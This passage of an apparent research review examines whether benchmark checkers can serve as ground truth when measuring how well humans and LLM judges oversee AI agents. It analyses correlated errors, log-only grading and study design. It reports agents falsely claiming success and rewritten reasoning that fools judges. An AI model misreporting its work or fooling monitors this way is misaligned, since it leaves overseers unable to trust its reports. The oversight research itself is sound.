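3. It replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record.
4. After the episode, the grader looks for that reply in the log and checks whether the request contained the expected data.

By design, MedAgentBench does not carry out the changes, which is stated in its paper but not in anything the agent reads. The grader never reads the record back to check for the change. In 60 of the 150 tasks that require a change, it relies on the log alone. In the other 90, it also reads some live data but still takes the change itself from the log.

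The published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. The benchmark's headline result, 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, combines that model's rate on these tasks with its rate on the lookup tasks. The scores may be a fair measure of whether agents can write a correct request, but if they are meant to measure whether agents updated patient records, every pass is false.

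Suppose researchers want to know whether patient records changed in 100 episodes. No records changed, but the grader passes the 60 episodes that contain a correct request. An overseer that reads only the log and knows the expected data passes the same 60, so its accuracy measured against the grader is 100%, although it is wrong about those 60. Another overseer opens the records, finds no changes and correctly rejects all 100 episodes, but its measured accuracy is 40% because it agrees with the grader on only 40.

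MedAgentBench is an extreme case, but other benchmarks also have tools that don't work as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data and found this problem in at least five. The tool for booking a rental car, for example, repeats the requested end time in its success message but never stores it. No AgentDojo task uses that tool, so this error can't have affected a score.

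### Judges misled by a log when the checker reads the database

A checker that reads the database can be right when the log is misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed episodes from τ²-bench. In 616 of them (36%), the agent's last message claimed a success that the database did not show. Five LLM judges, each tested with five prompts, tried to distinguish such episodes from real successes. The best result was an AUROC of 0.65, which means a 65% chance of rating a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would give 50%. The checker was right where these judges were wrong, so a faulty checker does not explain their low measured accuracy.

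Advani blames the agents' confident closing messages, but these can't be the whole explanation, because one of the five prompts left them out and still did no better than 0.65. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's final message and found no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed work. The rest of the log may contain too little evidence about the final state.

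Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps, but this is weak evidence of how well the judges perform. All the episodes in that test were failures, so a judge that recognised them all as failures would also score about 0.5.

A model-written checker can make the same mistake as a judge that trusts the log. In one τ²-bench banking task, Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed the step that records the customer's identity check. The dialogue still showed the customer giving a date of birth, and a checker written by a coding agent accepted this as proof of the check. The official checker found no record in the database and rejected the attempt. An overseer who read only the dialogue could easily have agreed with the model-written checker.

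### Requirements that neither one knows

Sometimes even the database looks right after an agent breaks a rule. τ²-bench has a tool that tops up the data on a customer's phone line. The tool's description requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this is switched off. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 episodes in which the line is suspended before the top-up and reactivated afterwards. The checker passed all of them, but it failed all of them after the team repaired the tool to refuse the top-up. To catch the error, an overseer has to know the rule and notice that the line was suspended at the time of the top-up. None of the benchmark's reference solutions tops up a suspended line, and it is unknown how often real agents do.

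*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a pass a "corrupt success" if the agent broke the required procedure. According to Advani, the study found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported, although it relied partly on LLM judges to find them. An overseer without the company's policy would probably pass many of these episodes too, while one who knows the policy would reject them and score lower as a result. Li found a similar disagreement on τ-bench, where one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the checker ignores.

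Missing rules can cause false fails as well. In an airline task described by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a silver member is entitled to one free bag. Claude Code, which had not seen the airline's policy, assumed that the ticket included no free bags and wrote a checker that rejected a correct booking. An overseer with the same information could make the same assumption.

### Models with similar training

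*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

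These percentages don't carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts, where two judges who are wrong about the same episode must have given the same verdict and would therefore agree 100% of the time. An overseer's score depends on how often both judges are wrong about the same episode.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does apply to such verdicts. With only two possible answers and no probabilities, it becomes

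similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

where the overlap is the share of cases in which both judges are right or both are wrong. Suppose a checker and an overseer are each 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is 82%: both are right on 81% of episodes and both wrong on 1%. If the observed overlap is 91%, the similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of episodes. More than half of each one's errors are then shared.

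Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more like one another's. The researchers note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

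In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language tasks for which 100 people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models therefore provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39]). Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were nearly as correlated (0.39) as those of models from the same company (0.44).

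If a checker and an overseer were each wrong on 15% of episodes and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 7.2% of episodes. The overseer's measured accuracy would then be 84.4%, close to its true accuracy of 85%. Measured accuracy would be 74.5% if the errors were unrelated, and 89.8% if the correlation were 0.60, the highest that Kohli found between two models. A moderate correlation can therefore happen to cancel the bias in measured accuracy, but researchers can't count on this without measuring the correlation.

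Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people share fewer errors with each other than models do with each other. The estimate doesn't measure how many errors a person shares with a model.

Results on test questions may also not apply to agents, because judges of a long episode may look at different parts of it, while judges of a short question all read the same text. Many checkers are also not models. Similar training can't explain an error by a program that compares two databases, unless a model helped write the program.

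Agent episodes provide some direct evidence of shared errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 human-labelled episodes of agents operating phones. They tried five judging methods with each of two models and listed, for each model, the episodes that at least four methods got wrong. The list for GPT-5-mini had 48 episodes and the list for Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78. Twenty-two episodes were on both lists, compared with about four expected if the two models' errors were unrelated.

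The team emphasises that the two models fail in opposite ways, since most of GPT-5-mini's errors were false fails and most of Qwen's were false passes. But 17 of the 18 most stubborn false passes on GPT-5-mini's list were also on Qwen's. Similar training may not be the reason for this overlap, because both models judged the same recordings and a misleading screenshot could have caused the same error in both.

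### Overseers who have seen the checker's verdict

An overseer who sees the checker's verdict may adopt its mistakes. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that invented verdicts attributed to fellow judges can mislead models. Human annotators in the Universal Verifier experiment were also swayed, though some of their changes were corrections.

The overseer in the previous section was 90% accurate, made errors unrelated to the checker's, and had a measured accuracy of 78%. If it switches to the checker's verdict in half of their disagreements, its measured accuracy rises to 89% but its true accuracy falls to 87.5%. If the checker were more accurate than the overseer, switching would raise both figures.

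### Errors in opposite directions

A checker and an overseer can share an error only if both wrongly pass an episode or both wrongly fail it. If one is too lenient and the other too strict, few of their errors can coincide.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that official checkers accepted wrong work more often than checkers written by models did. On Terminal-Bench, however, the checkers written by their system, Veritas, accepted only 15 of 33 reference solutions.

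The team measured agreement between the two kinds of checker with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the verdicts match, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each checker passes an attempt. The team counts a missing verdict as a mismatch. The published figures for Terminal-Bench imply that Veritas's checkers matched the official verdict on 146 of 189 attempts, or 77.2%. The match rate expected by chance is 57.5%, so κ is about 0.46. Of the 43 mismatches, 32 were on attempts that the official tests had passed and 11 on attempts that they had failed.

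The contrast is partly a result of how the team chose its data. It kept only tasks whose official checker accepted the reference solution, which ruled out false fails on those solutions. It also removed attempts whose official verdict it had found to be wrong. The kappa values therefore measure the model-written checkers' agreement with official verdicts that the team trusted, not how often both are wrong. Running the model-written checkers on the removed attempts would be a simple first test of shared errors.

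On the web tasks in AgentRewardBench, by contrast, the rule-based checkers were stricter than the LLM judges. Wang, Gu and colleagues found the same for two of three judges on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Their published percentages imply that the rule-based checker wrongly failed 10 of 205 episodes and wrongly passed 1. From each judge's own errors, one can calculate the range of accuracy it would have if researchers scored it against that checker.

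| Judge | False passes | False fails | True accuracy | Accuracy against the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 92.2% | 86.8% to 92.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 19 | 88.8% | 83.4% to 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18 | 5 | 88.8% | 83.4% to 89.3% |

GPT-5-mini can share at most 6 of the checker's 11 errors: the one false pass and five of the false fails. GPT-5.2 and Qwen are equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 could share all 11 errors and Qwen only 6. GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, could therefore score almost five points higher than the more lenient Qwen simply because it errs in the same direction as the checker.

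### Data for a direct measurement

Each existing dataset lacks something needed to measure the errors that checkers and overseers share. AgentRewardBench has expert labels, rule-based verdicts and LLM judgments for the same episodes, so researchers could use it to count the errors that rules and LLM judges share. But the expert labels serve as the ground truth, so researchers can't use them to test whether human overseers make the same errors.

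Li compares thousands of verdicts by model judges on coding patches with the test results, and finds that judges accept more of the patches that failed the tests when the agent is more capable. The tests may have wrongly rejected some of those patches. Independent human review of the patches is still pending, and without it, a judge's error in accepting a bad patch can look the same as a checker's error in rejecting a good one.

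A direct study of shared errors would need three judgments of each episode: the checker's verdict, an overseer's verdict recorded before seeing the checker's, and a verdict from experts who can inspect the final state and know all the rules. The sample would need to include both passes and fails. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends drawing audit samples at random with known probabilities, which lets researchers oversample rare kinds of episodes and correct for this afterwards.

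The study would also have to be fairly large. If a checker is wrong on 40 of 400 episodes and the overseer shares 12 of those errors, the estimated share is 30%, but the true share could be from about 18% to 45%.

Researchers could separate the causes of shared errors by randomly varying what overseers receive. Some would read only the log, while others could also open the database. Some would get the full policy, and some would see the checker's verdict. Running the experiment with both people and models as overseers would show whether models share more errors with a given checker than people do, given the same information.

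## Whether checker verdicts can serve as the truth in oversight experiments

An oversight experiment needs a trusted answer to score the overseer against. Early researchers planned to use experts but settled for exam answer keys. When the work is done by agents, a checker's verdict is the obvious substitute because it costs almost nothing. Whether a verdict is good enough depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

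### From experts to answer keys

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to use existing models to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman and colleagues explain it with Cotra's example of medical advice. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians then judge how well those people did.

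Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with answer keys, which they describe as a relaxation of the proposal. Their questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the whole story.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
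| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier publications | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The answer keys contained mistakes too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) later found errors in a non-negligible share of MMLU questions. If 5% of the keys were wrong, and people who chose a wrong answer picked one at random, the true gain from assistance on MMLU would be 19.5 points instead of the measured 18.2, so the conclusion would stand.

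Wrong labels are a bigger problem for agent episodes than for multiple-choice questions. Two wrong answers to a four-choice question may differ, but an episode is judged only as a success or a failure, so when the checker and the overseer are both wrong, they agree and the overseer is scored as correct. Researchers can also correct a fixed answer key once for everyone, whereas a checker produces a new label for every episode, and its error rate can change with the agent.

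Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. If researchers showed overseers the checker's verdict instead, the overseers could learn to predict the checker, including its mistakes.

### What recent experiments counted as true

Some experiments use raw checker verdicts as the truth. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tests Behavior Judge, a model that chooses among several runs of an agent, on 361 OSWorld tasks. The chosen run counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's checker.

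*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used a filtered set instead. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording should pass with its own instruction and fail with the other. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. Reviewers then checked the labels and dropped 327 of the 850 supposed successes because they had doubts they could not resolve. This filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the episodes an overseer would find hardest to judge.

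The team also selected a hard subset of 528 episodes on which three models often disagreed with the label. Wrong labels are likely to end up in this subset because capable models will disagree with them. If 2% of all 1,211 labels were wrong and every wrong label was in the hard subset, 4.5% of the labels there would be wrong. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 80.9% on the hard episodes and 92.6% on the others. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. In one episode, Claude Opus 4.7 objected that a copy of a code project was not in the folder named in the instruction. The episode is labeled a success, but a strict reviewer could agree with Claude.

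Researchers can also establish the truth by planting a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had to pass the supplied checks before handing in their work, so those checks would have counted all 71 cases as successes.

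Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took 100 correct episodes from a simulated customer-service desk and made 300 versions with one planted fault each. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct episodes just as often because it was reading the same text. When Mohammadi showed the model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 correct episodes.

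Planted faults give reliable labels, but they may not resemble the mistakes that real agents make. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty episodes, the reply states a different refund from the one the agent paid. In all 20 of its refund replies, a real agent that Mohammadi tested stated the amount it had paid. The mismatch gives an extra clue to a judge that reads the steps.

The table includes experiments from earlier sections.

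| Experiment | Overseers | What counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* | A model choosing among runs | Raw checker verdicts |
| Advani, on false claims of success | Five LLM judges | Raw checker verdicts |
| Li, on coding patches | LLM judges | Raw test results |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | Checkers written by models | Checker verdicts, filtered |
| Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues | Eleven models | Paired instructions, filtered by reviewers |
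| AgentRewardBench | Twelve LLM judges | Expert labels |
| Rosset and colleagues | Three LLM judges | Human labels |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues, on phone tasks | LLM judges | Human labels |
| *BabelJudge* (2026) | LLM judges | Damaged copies of a correct trajectory |
| Mohammadi | Two models | Planted faults |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people | Planted defects |

Only the last experiment measured how well people oversee an agent, and it did not rely on a benchmark's checker.

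### The case for checker verdicts

Human review is slow. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours on 850 of the *AgentHorizon* episodes, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, two experts who each labeled the same 400 episodes would need 200 hours in total. A checker can label them in the time it takes to run a program, and a deterministic checker gives the same episode the same verdict every time.

A program that reads a database is also unaffected by how convincing the agent sounds. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the agent's stated reasoning and left its actions and the screenshots unchanged. This led LLM judges to accept many failed episodes.

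The database may also contain evidence that the overseer never sees, which makes a checker that uses it less likely to repeat the overseer's mistakes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues instructed their model-written checkers to prioritize the final state over the trajectory, because an agent can claim work it has not done. A checker loses this advantage if it reads the agent's log, as in MedAgentBench, or is itself an LLM judge.

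### The case against them

An overseer who is right where the checker is wrong loses credit. Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiment, where a model-written checker that correctly rejects bad work gets a lower score if the official checker is too lenient.

Wrong checker verdicts are the biggest problem on hard tasks, where researchers most want to know whether assistance helps. A study might use only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 could not solve consistently, because easy tasks leave little room for improvement. OpenAI's reviewers judged most of those tasks to be seriously flawed, so many of the verdicts could be wrong.

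### Which conclusions survive

Comparing two methods on the same episodes is the safest use of checker verdicts. From the formula for measured agreement in an earlier section,

measured gain = true gain + 2 × increase in shared errors

where all three are shares of the episodes. The checker's overall error rate cancels out, but any change in shared errors counts double. The comparison is fairly safe if both methods give overseers the same evidence and neither uses a model that resembles the checker. It is much less safe if assistance consists of a summary written by a model that helped write the checker.

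Checker verdicts are also useful for screening. A team with twenty ideas for assisting overseers can use them to pick the most promising few, then pay experts to judge those. Large effects measured this way are safer to trust than small ones, as the MMLU example shows.

Researchers can't claim that an overseer is 95% accurate without knowing the label error rate. If up to 15% of the labels could be wrong, a measured accuracy of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy of 80% to 100%. Researchers also can't use raw verdicts to show that an overseer is better than the checker, because every disagreement counts as an error by the overseer.

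### Certified tasks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues used official verdicts as labels only on tasks that they had *certified*. They built attempts of known correctness for each task and applied up to five tests, which they call gates:

1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the attempts and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. If the team deletes one of the checker's conditions, at least one attempt reveals the change.
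4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the checker is at fault.
5. The verdicts stay the same over three runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks certified | Gates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 89 | All five |
| SWE-bench Verified | 140 | 138 | All five |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 33 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| TB-Science | 70 | 39 | 1, 2 and 4 |

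Most of the tasks excluded from the last two benchmarks failed because of the team's own systems, not because of faulty checkers.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues warn that certification is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label. Certification shows that a checker can separate the attempts they built, but agents may produce others. OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. At that rate, about 23 of the 140 tasks examined for certification would be flawed, but only two failed, both because their verdicts were unstable. A test that requires a function name the task never states can pass every certification gate, because it accepts the human fix and rejects an empty patch.

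Certification also changes the mix of tasks. On τ²-bench, it removed all 24 tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An experiment on the remaining tasks would provide little evidence of whether overseers can recognise a correct refusal.

### Other remedies and their costs

Experts can re-judge a random sample of episodes, including some on which the overseer and the checker agree. This measures label error on the episodes in the experiment, which certification does not do. The experts should judge each episode before seeing either verdict, because a verdict could sway them, as it did some annotators in the Universal Verifier study. Experts also make mistakes, so more than one can judge each episode. In that study, two annotators judged each episode and a third broke ties.

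Adding more checkers takes less time than expert review. Dong and colleagues cite an LLM judge that cut the time needed to evaluate an agent's work from 86 hours to 2 and agreed with experts about 90% of the time. They still advise researchers to audit such judges against human labels before relying on their scores. Extra checkers help most if they use different evidence, such as a database comparison and a judge that reads screenshots. Disagreements between checkers help identify which episodes need expert review, but checkers can also agree on a wrong label.

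Researchers can also report the full range of accuracy that the label error allows.

| Remedy | Cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Certified tasks | Building attempts once per benchmark and reviewing unexpected verdicts | Unfair tests, and mistakes that no built attempt contains |
| Expert review of a random sample | 50 hours for 100 episodes, with two experts at 15 minutes each | The experts' own errors |
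| Several checkers | Mostly computing time | Errors that all the checkers share |
| Reporting a range | Almost nothing, once researchers have an upper limit on label error | None if the limit is right, but the range may be too wide to be useful |

### A design with 400 episodes

Suppose researchers expect assistance to raise overseers' accuracy from 80% to 85%. They collect 400 episodes and have two people judge each one, one with assistance and the other without. They balance the order of the two conditions, because practice and feedback can matter more than assistance. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results.

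Suppose the assisted and unassisted judgments differ on 48 episodes, with the assisted judgment right on 34 and the unassisted on 14. The difference of 20 episodes is the 5-point gain. The table shows how label error affects the chance of detecting a true gain of this size at the 5% significance level, assuming the checker's errors are unrelated to the overseers'.

| Label error | Expected measured gain | Chance of detecting it | Episodes needed to match 400 with perfect labels |
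|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 83% | 400 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 74% | 494 |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 64% | 625 |
| 15% | 3.5 points | 52% | 816 |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 41% | 1,111 |

Researchers who want roughly an 80% chance of success can therefore tolerate a label error of only about 2%. This assumes that overseers are fairly consistent. If the two judgments differed on 80 episodes, consistent with the 80% agreement between annotators in the Universal Verifier study, the chance would be only 61% even with perfect labels.

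If the errors are related, a measured gain may not be real. With a label error of 10%, the checker is wrong on 40 of the 400 episodes. Suppose assistance leads overseers to repeat 10 more of those errors and to avoid 10 of their own mistakes on other episodes. Their true accuracy stays the same, but their measured accuracy rises by 5 points. To be sure that a measured 5-point gain reflects a rise in true accuracy, without knowing which labels are wrong, the researchers would need fewer than 10 wrong labels, or a label error below 2.5%.

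Measuring the label error more precisely is a poor use of expert time. Experts would have to review about 140 random episodes to estimate an error of 10% to within 4 points. If the measured gain were 4 points and the errors were unrelated, the corrected gain would be between 4.5 and 5.6 points. The correction would not make the gain any easier to detect, because it also magnifies random variation. The correction would also be wrong if assistance changed the shared errors.

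A better method is to have two experts review the 48 episodes on which the two judgments differ. The review takes them 24 hours and removes the checker from the comparison. If the experts are right, the chance of detecting the gain returns to 83%, whatever the checker's error rate.

To also report the assisted overseers' accuracy, the researchers need to examine some of the other 352 episodes. If 10% of the checker's labels are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the checker would disagree with both judgments on about 72 of these episodes and agree with them on about 280. Experts could review all 72 and a random sample of 70 from the 280, which would take another 71 hours. They might find that the overseers were wrong on 41 of the 72 and 1 of the 70. Together with the 14 mistakes among the first 48 episodes, the estimated accuracy would be about 85%. But one error in a sample of 70 is compatible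 with 1 to about 22 errors among the 280, so the true accuracy on these 400 episodes could be anywhere from 81% to 86%.
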